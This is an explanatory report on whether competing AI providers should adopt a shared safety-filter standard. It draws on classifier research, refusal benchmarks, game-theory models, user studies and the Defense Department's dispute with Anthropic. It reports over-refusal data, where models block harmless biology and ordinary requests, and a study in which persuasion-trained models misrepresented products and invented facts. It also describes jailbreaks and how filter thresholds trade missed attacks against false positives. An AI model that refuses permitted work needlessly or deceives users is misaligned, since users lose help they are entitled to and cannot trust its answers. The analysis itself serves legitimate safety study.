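# Should competing AI providers share a common safeguard standard? Competition and the strictness of model safety filters

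## Safety filters and why competition might loosen them

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large AI models that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. A small number of users want help with a crime or a weapon, and providers take measures, called safeguards, to keep the models from giving it. Safeguards include identity checks, account monitoring and refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests. They also include safety filters, or classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they rate as harmful.

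Providers mostly decide how strict their own filters are. A strict filter stops more misuse, but it also turns away more customers who meant no harm, and those customers can go to a competitor. If users leave for whichever provider refuses least, every provider has a reason to loosen its filter, while the harm from a loose filter falls on everyone. One remedy is a common safeguard standard that all competing providers would meet. Opponents fear that a few large companies could then agree among themselves on what their customers may ask, and that smaller rivals would have to follow. Which danger is greater depends partly on how filters work and partly on who bears the consequences when one fails.

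### How a filter sits around a model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads the answer as the model writes it, and after every token (a word or piece of a word) it scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold the company set in advance, the system cuts the answer off. Both classifiers learned from examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted topics (such as explaining high-school chemistry) and forbidden ones (such as purifying restricted chemicals).

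Anthropic built the filter mainly to stop jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so finding one can give access to a whole subject. In automated tests by Sharma and colleagues, the model refused 14% of jailbreak attempts with refusal training alone and more than 95% with the filter added. The filter also made the product slightly worse for everyone else, raising refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. An early prototype, tuned mainly for robustness, refused far more ordinary requests.

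A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented a successor that works in two stages. A probe, which is a small calculation on the numbers the model already produces while it writes, screens every conversation. The probe sends flagged conversations to a stronger classifier, which uses more compute and reads the request and the answer together. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because a flag only triggers this second check. In one version of the design, about a tenth of all traffic reached the second stage. Anthropic reports that the finished system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real use and added roughly 1% to computing costs. Paid attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak.

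Whichever design a company uses, it still has to choose the threshold. When Cunningham and colleagues compared designs, they set the thresholds so that a filter would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of exchanges between people and chatbots, and then measured how much protection the filter provided. For the first stage of the two-stage design, which takes less compute, they instead chose a threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. Both procedures are reasonable, and a company will lean toward the first if it cares more about annoyed customers and toward the second if it cares more about missed attacks.

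Google lets developers who build products on its Gemini models choose how strictly to filter each category of content. Its guide for these developers, *Safety settings*, lists four levels: Off, Block few, Block some and Block most. The default is Off for Gemini 2.5 and later models, although separate protections against harms such as the endangerment of children always apply. The defaults used to be stricter. An older version of the guide, written for the interface that preceded Gemini, lists Block some or Block most as the default, depending on the category. A later version lists Block none for newer models and Block some for the rest.

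The documents don't show that competition made Google less strict. Google's stated reason for the change is that the newer models are safe enough without the extra filter, and refusal training may well now prevent some of the outputs that the filter used to block. An outsider therefore can't judge how strict the whole product is from the filter's setting alone.

### What a stricter setting costs

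Because harmful requests are rare, filtering has drawbacks that are easy to underestimate. For example, a hypothetical provider might receive 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Strict setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 50,000 | about 5,000 |
| Harmful share of everything blocked | about 1 in 530 | about 1 in 64 |

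A false positive is a harmless request that the filter blocks. Even at the looser setting, nearly everyone the filter blocks has done nothing wrong. Moving from the looser setting to the strict one stops 15 more harmful requests and adds about 45,000 false positives, or about 3,000 for each additional harmful request stopped.

Whether that trade is good depends on what the 15 requests were for. If they would have produced insults, almost nobody would accept wrongly blocking 3,000 customers to prevent one. If one of them would have given a competent person a missing step toward a pathogen, blocking 3,000 customers is worth it, and a provider might add a safety margin, blocking requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The right strictness therefore depends on how severe the harm would be.

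False positives also affect some users more than others. Much work in biology and computer security is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge serves legitimate and harmful purposes, so a specialist's ordinary question can look a lot like an attacker's. A provider with a strict weapons filter will mostly irritate people who know the subject and have professional reasons to ask, and who can compare products and switch.

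The trade-off in the table holds for one filter at one time. A better filter can reduce both missed attacks and false positives. Anthropic's second design cut refusals of harmless queries from 0.38% to 0.05% and also resisted attackers better. Cunningham and colleagues write that the earlier refusal rate and computing cost had limited how widely the company could use the filter. Commercial pressure can thus push a provider to pay for a better classifier, but it can also push the provider to raise the threshold and let more through, which is quicker and costs nothing.

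### The competition argument as a two-firm game

Many in the field hold that competition erodes safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), lists race dynamics and coordination failures among the forces that make every category of AI risk worse. A small model, in which all the numbers are invented, shows what must be true for competition to loosen safety filters.

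Two firms sell similar AI models, and each chooses a strict or a loose filter. If both choose the same strictness, each earns 100. If only one loosens, it takes 10 from its rival, because some customers prefer fewer refusals. The total harm from misuse is 10 if both are strict, 45 if one is loose and 50 if both are. Most of this harm is what economists call an externality, because it falls on people who have no dealings with either firm, such as the victims of a cyberattack. Both firms bear some of the harm through lawsuits, public distrust of AI or new regulation, whichever of them caused it.

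Each firm's payoff is its income minus its share of the harm. That share is a tenth of all harm in the first case and half in the second.

| Own filter / rival's filter | Income | Total harm | Payoff, bearing a tenth | Payoff, bearing half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict / strict | 100 | 10 | 99 | 95 |
| Loose / strict | 110 | 45 | 105.5 | 87.5 |
| Strict / loose | 90 | 45 | 85.5 | 67.5 |
| Loose / loose | 100 | 50 | 95 | 75 |

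If each firm bears a tenth of the harm, it does better by loosening whatever its rival does. Loosening raises its payoff from 99 to 105.5 against a strict rival, and from 85.5 to 95 against a loose one. Both firms therefore loosen and get 95 each, although they would get 99 each if both stayed strict. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it leads to a race to the bottom in which competitors each loosen their safeguards because the others do or might, until all are looser than any of them would choose together. The two firms' combined income is 200 in every case, so loosening creates no wealth, but when both firms loosen, the harm rises from 10 to 50. Promising to stay strict would not help much, since each firm gains by breaking the promise. An outside party would have to penalize loosening, and the penalty would have to exceed 9.5 to make strictness the better choice whatever the rival did.

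With half of the harm, a firm whose rival is strict now gets 95 by staying strict and 87.5 by loosening, so it stays strict. A firm whose rival is loose gets 67.5 by staying strict and 75 by loosening, so it loosens. This is a Stag Hunt: both strict and both loose are stable outcomes, and both firms prefer the strict one. With these numbers, a firm does best to be strict as long as it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be strict too. To assure each other, the firms need a credible way to see each other's filters, but they don't need anyone to force them to be strict.

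In this model, liability deters a firm from loosening first only if the firm bears more than about 29% of the harm. At that share, its portion of the additional 35 in harm equals the 10 it would win from its rival. Even full liability would not deter a firm whose rival has already loosened, because following the rival recovers 10 of income and adds only 5 to the total harm.

One loose provider undoes most of the benefit of the others' caution. If both firms are strict, they prevent 40 units of harm, but if one loosens, 35 of those units return. Someone who wants help with an attack needs only one provider that gives it, and can try the second if the first refuses. The remaining strict firm still prevents 5 units of harm by stopping the few people who give up easily or never look elsewhere. With ten providers the problem is worse, since a determined user refused by nine strict ones could still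 turn to the tenth.

How much harm moves in this way depends on how capable the loose provider's model is. If it is much weaker than the others, an attacker gains less by switching, and the strict firms' caution prevents more harm. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters, so for some kinds of misuse attackers may always have an unfiltered alternative. The strict firms' filters then protect the public only from the harm their models could add to what freely available models already make possible, which is called marginal risk.

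*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,535 short scenarios to test how AI models behave in strategic situations. In one, the narrator is the head of trust and safety at a fictional company, negotiating an informal joint standard against abuse with its main competitor. If both companies enforce strict safeguards, both give up some lucrative but risky customers, and malicious use drops sharply. If only one does, the risky customers go to the other and the world is hardly safer. The narrator's best outcome is to loosen quietly while the competitor stays strict, and the worst is to be the only strict one, which is the same ranking as in the tenth-share column above. The ranking is also the same in a second scenario, where two AI platforms choose whether to restrict political manipulation.

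The match is not evidence about real markets, because a language model wrote the scenarios from a description of a risk and the payoff ranking of a chosen game. How risks were matched to games is more informative. Cobben and colleagues found that a risk involving several actors fitted about three different games on average. They associate the adoption of safe practices with the Stag Hunt, where actors will cooperate if they are assured that others will too. The same dispute over safeguards can require compulsion or only reassurance, depending on payoffs that the participants may not know.

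Firms also meet more than once. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studies a race in which the unsafe move brings more progress in every round but adds to the risk that the winner suffers a setback. In its theoretical benchmark, taken from earlier work by Domingos and Han, the most common strategy is to always play unsafe when the maximum risk is 10%, to open unsafe and then copy the opponent at 60%, and to open safe and then copy at 90%. This resembles the move from a tenth of the harm to a half, except that a player that copies its opponent has to see what the opponent did, and a firm can't easily observe a rival's threshold.

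Two assumptions in the two-firm game are questionable. The first is that customers leave over refusals, which needs to be measured. The second is that the outcome is better when both firms stay strict. The game assigns no value to the 45,000 harmless requests per million that a looser filter would let through, because total income stays at 200 regardless. If answers to those requests were worth more than 40 in the game's units, the outcome would be better when both firms loosened their filters, and competition would have corrected an excess of caution. This seems very unlikely for weapons of mass destruction but is probably true for rude jokes. Competition produces a race to the bottom only if the harm from looser filters outweighs the benefit of fewer false positives, and that has to be argued separately for each kind of content.

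The phrase also has a second, easily confused use. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) apply it to language models that they trained to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models began to misrepresent products and make up facts. Training caused this behavior without anyone having to choose it, whereas someone at the company chooses a filter's threshold.

### A theory in which competition raises safety spending

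*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to an AI system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then bargains with the provider over its fee, decides how much to spend on additional safety training of its own, and finally competes for customers.

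Accidents cost an agency money, and the cost per unit sold falls as safety data accumulates, according to the formula $a + b/n^{\beta}$. Here $n$ is the effective amount of safety data, $a$ is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and $b$ and $\beta$ describe how large the avoidable part is and how fast it shrinks. An agency keeps buying data until the next example costs as much as it saves. That point is

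$$k_m = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of one more example and $A$ measures how much the agency's profit suffers when its costs go up.

Competition affects safety spending through $A$. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more, partly by taking sales from other agencies. Those captured sales add nothing to the industry's total, so each agency invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. $A$ is $(2+\gamma(m-2))/(2-\gamma)$ times the value that would be best for the industry, where $m$ is the number of agencies and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With $\gamma$ at one half, the factor is about 1.3 for two agencies and 2.3 for five, though spending grows by less than that.

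As in the two-firm game, providers want to take customers from a rival, but here that has the opposite effect because the harm falls on somebody else. An agency suffers from its own chatbot's mistakes, while a provider whose filter misses a weapons request mostly doesn't, since the victims are strangers and the harm may never be traced back. Both theories can be right about their own kind of failure. It seems quite plausible that competition makes AI products more accurate and polite but less strict about rare, severe misuse.

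Even in this theory, the provider may invest too little in safety training, because the training benefits every agency but the bargained fees return only part of that benefit to the provider. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more, but they bargain one at a time and have no way to do so. Companies like Anthropic and Google, which run the filters on the leading models, correspond to the provider, so the encouraging half of the result applies to their business customers and the discouraging half to them. Tsoy also finds that stronger competition can lower total safety spending by reducing the profits that fund it.

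The model has further limits for this question. It covers everyday errors that more data can reduce, explicitly excludes catastrophic risk, and has only one provider. An appendix sketches a market with several providers, where businesses find it costly to switch, and concludes that only the fees would change. But those providers compete on price, and none wins customers by refusing fewer requests. The most important limit is that safety spending in the model never makes the AI less useful, which is a fair assumption for buying a better classifier but not for setting a stricter threshold, which always adds false positives.

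### Four things a common standard can mean

People who argue about a common standard are often arguing about different proposals, and the two-firm game helps to tell them apart.

The least demanding proposal is an agreed way to test and report how strict a product is. At present, even one company can use two scales. Google's guide for Gemini developers describes a filter that blocks content according to the probability that it is unsafe, regardless of how severe the harm would be. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, which covers the company's business platform, describes a default method that also scores severity. The same label, such as "block medium and above", can therefore stand for two different rules. A refusal rate on a fixed set of ordinary conversations, like the 0.1% on WildChat, is a start, but it counts only false positives. A filter that blocked one conversation in a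 thousand at random would get the same score while letting almost all harmful requests through, so a usable measure must count those too. A shared measure wouldn't change the firms' payoffs. It could be all that is missing where each firm bears half of the harm, because firms could then verify each other's strictness, but where each bears a tenth, it would only record how they loosen their filters.

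Providers could also share a tool, such as a classifier or a list of forbidden material. This would save money, especially for small companies that can't build a good filter themselves. It would not make providers equally strict, since each could still choose its own threshold. They would also share the tool's errors. If one company's filter wrongly blocks a researcher, the researcher can now try another company, but that would not help if every company used the same filter. A single successful jailbreak would work on every product, although an attacker needs only one vulnerable product anyway. A single repair could then protect all the products.

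A common floor is a minimum level of safeguards that every provider must meet and may exceed, usually for severe harms such as help with biological weapons. It is the only one of the four that directly addresses the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it stops providers from choosing safeguards looser than the minimum. In Tsoy's model, a required minimum below what businesses already do changes nothing, a higher one raises safety spending, and a very strict one reduces profits until businesses stop using the AI or the provider leaves the market. Any provider not bound by the floor can still allow most of the harm that the others prevent.

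The most demanding version of a common standard would apply identical rules to all content, with every provider using the same thresholds for insults, sex and violence as well as for weapons. The competition argument gives this version little support. Much of the harm from insults, sex and violence, where there is any, falls on the user who asked for the content or on the company whose brand appears next to it, and customers want different things. Google gives the example of a studio writing video game dialogue, which may reasonably allow more violent text than the maker of another product would. Under identical rules, the studio and the maker of a children's homework helper would get the same filter, and neither could get a different one from a competitor.

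## How far filters differ, and what users do when a model refuses

In the two-firm game, the race to the bottom starts when customers leave over refusals. Researchers have measured how much AI products differ in strictness and have good evidence that people dislike refusals, but they know much less about whether people then switch providers.

### How much strictness varies

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) sent 2,680 harmful prompts to each of 14 models. The prompts cover 335 kinds of risk, from weapons to academic cheating, in four languages. Another AI model scored each answer 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 1.00, but filters on the developer interface blocked every prompt before it reached them, so these scores measure only the filters. The other models' averages ranged from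 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

| Average score by subject | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Fraud | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Hate speech | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Erotic content | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
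| Advice in regulated fields | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| All subjects | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

Only Mistral Large differs greatly from the other models on hate speech. On weapons, where people most often want a common minimum standard, the five models are spread over almost the whole scale. Models also differ in which topics they treat most strictly, which the overall score doesn't show. For example, xAI's Grok is stricter than Gemini about fraud but looser about erotica.

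Every prompt in the test is harmful, so a product that refused everything would score 1.00, and the test can't detect false positives. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) covers both kinds of error in biology. It has 47 sets of three prompts, in which the scientific task stays the same and only the target changes. In one set, the user wants to design a protein that binds tightly to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a toxin that the US government lists as a dangerous agent. Nineteen models received each prompt five times in May 2026. Their refusal rates ran from under 1% to about 95%, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused most often. A developer's home country did not predict how often its model refused.

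Weidener and colleagues measured how well a model separated harmless targets from dangerous ones by subtracting its refusal rate on the harmless targets from its rate on the dangerous ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.79, although it ranked only seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions of Opus without refusing more of the dangerous targets, so its additional refusals fell on harmless ones. The measure is imperfect because even the prompts about toxins describe legitimate research, and refusing them is not obviously right. But it does show that two products can refuse equally often and protect the public to very different degrees.

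Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse, because they ask for help in making something more harmful with no medical or defensive purpose. Eight of the 19 models refused at least 95% of the time, but three open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2, refused only about 1% of the time. *UniSAFE* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, reports working safety filters in the leading commercial models but in none of the open ones. A determined person can therefore already turn to open models, at least for whatever help those models are capable of giving.

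Strictness varies within companies too. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) put 100 sensitive questions and statements to Gemini and ChatGPT, once through the public website and once through the developer interface, and asked several judges which of the two answers held back more. According to GPT-4o, one of the AI judges, the website's answer held back more in 18% of cases for both products, and the developer interface's answer in 9% of cases for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT. The human annotators saw smaller gaps of only two prompts per product, with 6% against 4% for Gemini and 3% against 1% for ChatGPT. Claude Haiku 4.5, another AI judge, found a far larger gap for ChatGPT, with 78% against 5%.

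All the judges found the websites stricter, but their estimates vary too widely to say how much stricter. Lipphardt and colleagues suspect that companies filter their public sites more because an embarrassing answer there does more damage to their reputation. If so, competition would probably loosen filters first on the developer interface, where customers build their own products.

Filters also change without notice. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) track refusals on more than 400 social issues in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* and can detect unannounced changes in company policy. A common standard would have to specify which product and interface it covers, and someone would have to keep testing after a product is first certified.

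### How users react

The largest study of how people judge refusals uses Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, keeping only those with a single prompt so that each vote concerned one pair of answers. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand, distinguishing ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or decency, from technical refusals, which cite something the model can't do, such as looking up today's gold price. A classifier trained on these labels chose the right category 88% of the time.

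| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

When one model answered normally and the other refused on ethical grounds, the refusal won 4% of the time. Some of this could be because weaker models refuse more, or because refusals are short. After adjusting for the models involved and the length of the answers, Pasch still found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, compared with 21 for a technical refusal, where the model said it couldn't answer rather than that it wouldn't.

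The penalty for refusing was smaller on clearly sensitive prompts. Pasch ran every prompt that had drawn an ethical refusal through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence or illegal activity. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of the time and lost 43%, compared with 7% and 55% for the rest. For prompts about illegal activity, the win rate reached 15%. These are still poor results. The tool flagged only 30% of the refused prompts, which may be the more important figure. The others included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Much of the commercial cost of refusing comes from requests that hardly anyone needs to block, and a company can avoid that part by building a better filter.

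How a model refuses also matters. Longer refusals did better in Pasch's data, and *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) directly tested different ways of refusing. Each of the 480 participants rated eight exchanges with a chatbot. Before each exchange, they read a harmless or malicious motive to adopt. For example, a person asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a book or someone looking for material to offend people. The chatbot then refused flatly, refused with reasons, offered something related, answered partially or answered fully. Partial answers gave general information without actionable details, and didn't mention that anything had been left out.

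Participants liked full answers best. Partial answers were by far the best alternative and reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The motive participants had adopted made almost no difference. People playing a role may react differently from people who need the answer, but if the result holds, a provider can withhold dangerous details and lose much less goodwill than it would by refusing outright. This weakens the pressure to loosen filters. Zheng and colleagues found that models rarely gave partial answers unprompted, although Weidener and colleagues saw a similar pattern of hedging and then helping in nine of 18 leading models a year later. Partial answers also have a drawback for honest users. A biologist who gets a deliberately vague answer may think it is the best the model can do, whereas after an open refusal she would at least know to look elsewhere.

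Votes and ratings record opinions, but Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured what users did after a model refused or answered. A model's word choice is partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and answers a nearly identical one. Comparing the users in these two situations comes close to an experiment. Kireyev made this comparison using public logs of 15 models and recorded whether the user wrote again after the first response.

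Kireyev could make 13 reasonably precise estimates from the logs, each for one model with one group of users. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Simply comparing refused users with others would have given much larger figures for some models. With Koala-13b, an early open model, refused users were 21 points less likely to continue, but the gap shrank to 3 points once Kireyev accounted for the tendency of people who ask risky questions to leave early whatever the model replies.

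How many users a model loses by refusing depends on who they are. A refusal by GPT-4o reduced continued use by 7.6 points among WildChat users in general and by 2.9 points in a sample weighted toward risky prompts. One group, using GPT-3.5, seemed to write more after a refusal, though the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. Of their non-empty replies, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. People who badly want something a filter blocks may therefore try the same product several times before they try a competitor, and a provider that watches for repeated attempts can catch some of them.

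The users Kireyev studied were mostly enthusiasts and testers, and several of the models date from 2023. The method also fails for the strictest products. Llama-2-13b refused 68% of risky prompts, so predictably that there were too few comparable answers to set against the refusals. Most importantly, someone who stops writing has ended a conversation and may well return to the same provider an hour later.

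### Why uniform rules could favour the largest companies

If users do choose between AI models partly by how often the models refuse, a common standard changes which companies they choose. To find out how, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, built a model of demand using votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). In their model, users decide whether to make a safe or a risky request, and which AI model is likely to give them the best answer, given the chance of a refusal. Kireyev and Vitorino used the votes to estimate how much people care about quality and about refusals, which let them recalculate each AI model's market share under different moderation rules.

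A simple version with invented numbers shows why the rules matter. A proprietary model gives answers worth 3 to the user, and a weaker open model gives answers worth 2. A refusal is worth nothing. Neither model ever refuses a safe request. If a model refuses a share $r$ of risky requests and its answers are worth $q$, the user can expect

$$v = (1-r)\,q$$

from it. The standard formula for such choices gives the proprietary model a share of

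$$\frac{e^{v_1}}{e^{v_1}+e^{v_2}}$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the values of the proprietary and the open model. The formula lets the better option win more often without winning every time, because tastes differ. One request in ten is risky.

| Rules | Risky requests refused (proprietary / open) | Proprietary share of safe requests | Proprietary share of risky requests | Proprietary share of all requests |
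|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sets its own | 80% / 10% | 73% | 23% | 68% |
| Both strict | 80% / 80% | 73% | 55% | 71% |
| Both loose | 10% / 10% | 73% | 71% | 73% |

When each company sets its own rules, the open model wins most of the risky requests despite its lower quality, because it answers them. Under uniform rules, it loses that advantage and has to compete on quality. The proprietary model gains whether the uniform rules are strict or loose, so in this example the concentration comes from the uniformity itself.

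Kireyev and Vitorino reach the same conclusion from the actual votes. Proprietary models gave better answers, held larger market shares and refused more often. Their strictness left room for lower-quality open models to compete for risky prompts, which made the market less concentrated. Requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could increase concentration in favour of the proprietary models. This is probably the best empirical argument against a common standard, especially one that sets identical rules for all content.

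This argument is much weaker against a common floor for severe harms. The size of the effect depends on how many requests the rules touch. If three requests in a hundred were risky instead of ten, the move to uniformly strict rules would raise the proprietary model's overall share by about one percentage point instead of three. Requests for help with biological weapons are far rarer than that. Some of the competition a floor would remove is competition to answer dangerous requests, which few people would want to keep. A floor also may not bind open-weight models in practice. If so, they would keep their niche, and the floor would do less good.

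Such a model also calculates market shares from votes, which are an imperfect proxy for purchases. LMArena picks the two AI models at random and hides their names until after the vote, so price, habit and brand don't affect the vote. The visitor sees both answers and gives up nothing by choosing one. A customer who wants to switch after a refusal has to open another product, perhaps pay for it, and do without whatever the old one had stored about them.

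### From disliking a refusal to changing provider

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Gemini for 25%, Claude for 7%, Grok for 2% and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek for under 1%. About two thirds of these users therefore rely mainly on an assistant from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose filters blocked every prompt in Naphade and colleagues' test. The survey results don't cover refusals, but if most people chose the assistant that refuses least, DeepSeek would be expected to have a larger share and ChatGPT a smaller one.

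The comparison is rough, because that test used developer interfaces and the people in Zou's survey mostly use apps. Differences in quality and brand could also hide a real effect of refusals. ChatGPT might have 62% of users if it refused less, and a gain of a few points matters to a company deciding whether to loosen its filter. Still, given the survey, refusals are unlikely to be among the main reasons consumers choose one chatbot over another.

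Many people also use more than one assistant. Four in five had tried a second one, and about 43% regularly used different products for different kinds of tasks. About 20% had used Grok in the past month, ten times as many as called it their main assistant. When ChatGPT refuses a question, these people can ask another product without cancelling anything, then return to ChatGPT for the next question.

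When users switch providers only for the refused request, the provider that refused keeps the customer and has less reason to loosen its filter. Companies may therefore be under less pressure to race to the bottom than the competition argument implies. In the two-firm game, a firm that bears a tenth of the harm would not loosen first if it won only 3 from its rival instead of 10, because its share of the additional harm is 3.5. But someone planning an attack can switch just as easily, so the strict provider's caution prevents no more harm than before, and the public remains just as exposed to the company with the loosest filter.

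Business customers have stronger reasons to leave. Weidener and colleagues point out that in an automated research process, where a model directs a chain of other programs, one refusal stops the whole chain. They cite an earlier test in which three of six leading models refused every protein-design task. Someone building such a system will choose a model that doesn't refuse the tasks it needs, and switching models through a developer interface can take very little work. Public complaints about the strict filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 show similar frustration, but they don't show how many users left.

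Data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, give only ambiguous evidence of such departures. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) describes developers adopting improved models within weeks, but also persistent demand for particular models even though switching seems easy. OpenRouter's traffic comes disproportionately from programming tools and from apps in which users chat with invented characters, and the second group has an obvious interest in loose filters. It is also hard to tell from usage alone why a developer chose an open model. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of comparable ability, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, so a company that moves from a strict proprietary model to a loose open one may want to avoid the filter or just to save money.

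### A customer that left: the Defense Department and Anthropic

The clearest case of a customer leaving over restrictions involves the US government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred the military from using Claude to run lethal autonomous weapons in combat or to spy on Americans on a mass scale. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused.

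Hegseth then did more than switch providers. On March 3, he formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Anthropic sued and lost 2–1 in a federal appeals court on September 25.

Meanwhile, the department was testing models from Anthropic's competitors OpenAI, Google and xAI by June to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the last stage of the move. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report that cites the BBC, confirmed in early October that the department had stopped using Claude and was working more with Google, xAI and OpenAI. The department missed its own deadline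 by about two months because Claude was part of so many of its systems.

Even this customer did not leave completely. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that the Air Force warned its contractors in July to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by September 1, then within a month told them to disregard the instruction for now. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, kept access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Senior officials there argued that without it, finding and fixing weaknesses in the department's own systems would be far harder. A provider with a better product can evidently be stricter and still keep some of a customer's business, which fits the consumer market as well.

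It is harder to establish whether consumers moved the other way, toward the company that had refused. In Zou's survey, three months after Hegseth's declaration, 34% of users had used Claude in the past month and 7% called it their main assistant, but a single survey isn't enough to establish whether either figure had risen. Among people who ranked both assistants in each comparison, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT and 66% trusted it more than Gemini. Of Claude's users, 34% paid for it, compared with 32% of ChatGPT's. Anthropic's restrictions evidently did not stop it from attracting trust and paying customers. But the figures don't show that the restrictions were the reason, since people who already trusted Anthropic may have been more likely to try Claude.

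The dispute is also an imperfect test of the competition argument. It concerned contract terms on what the military could do with the model, whereas a safety filter determines which requests the model answers. Few customers can declare a supplier a national security risk, either. But the dispute shows that a large buyer may object to a provider's restrictions strongly enough to switch to a competitor, at considerable cost to itself. A common minimum standard set by government would have done little to protect Anthropic, because the customer demanding looser terms was part of the government that would have had to enforce the standard.

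## Filters on sexual content: AI Dungeon, Stable Diffusion 2 and Grok

Companies have publicly tightened and loosened their restrictions on sexual content several times, sometimes within weeks. These changes test the competition argument more directly than surveys and votes do, because in each case a company chose to change its restrictions, and often explained why.

Loosening a filter on sexual content can mean letting adults read or view lawful sexual material they asked for. That rarely harms anyone else, so competition may just be correcting excessive caution. Loosening can also mean dropping protection for people who never consented, such as a woman whose photo a stranger wants to sexualise, or a child. That harms outsiders, so it is the kind of loosening to look for in a race to the bottom.

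### AI Dungeon: a filter that the supplier demanded

In AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, a language model continues the story a player types. In early 2021 the game's developer, Latitude, got all its language models from OpenAI. That April, OpenAI learned from a new monitoring system that some players were typing words that led the game to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act at once, according to a WIRED article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI.

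Latitude agreed with banning such material, but AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* explains that OpenAI offered it only two ways to comply. Latitude could build its own filter in a very short time, or it could adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked topics such as sex in general and fantasy violence. It built its own in a hurry because it thought OpenAI might otherwise shut the game down.

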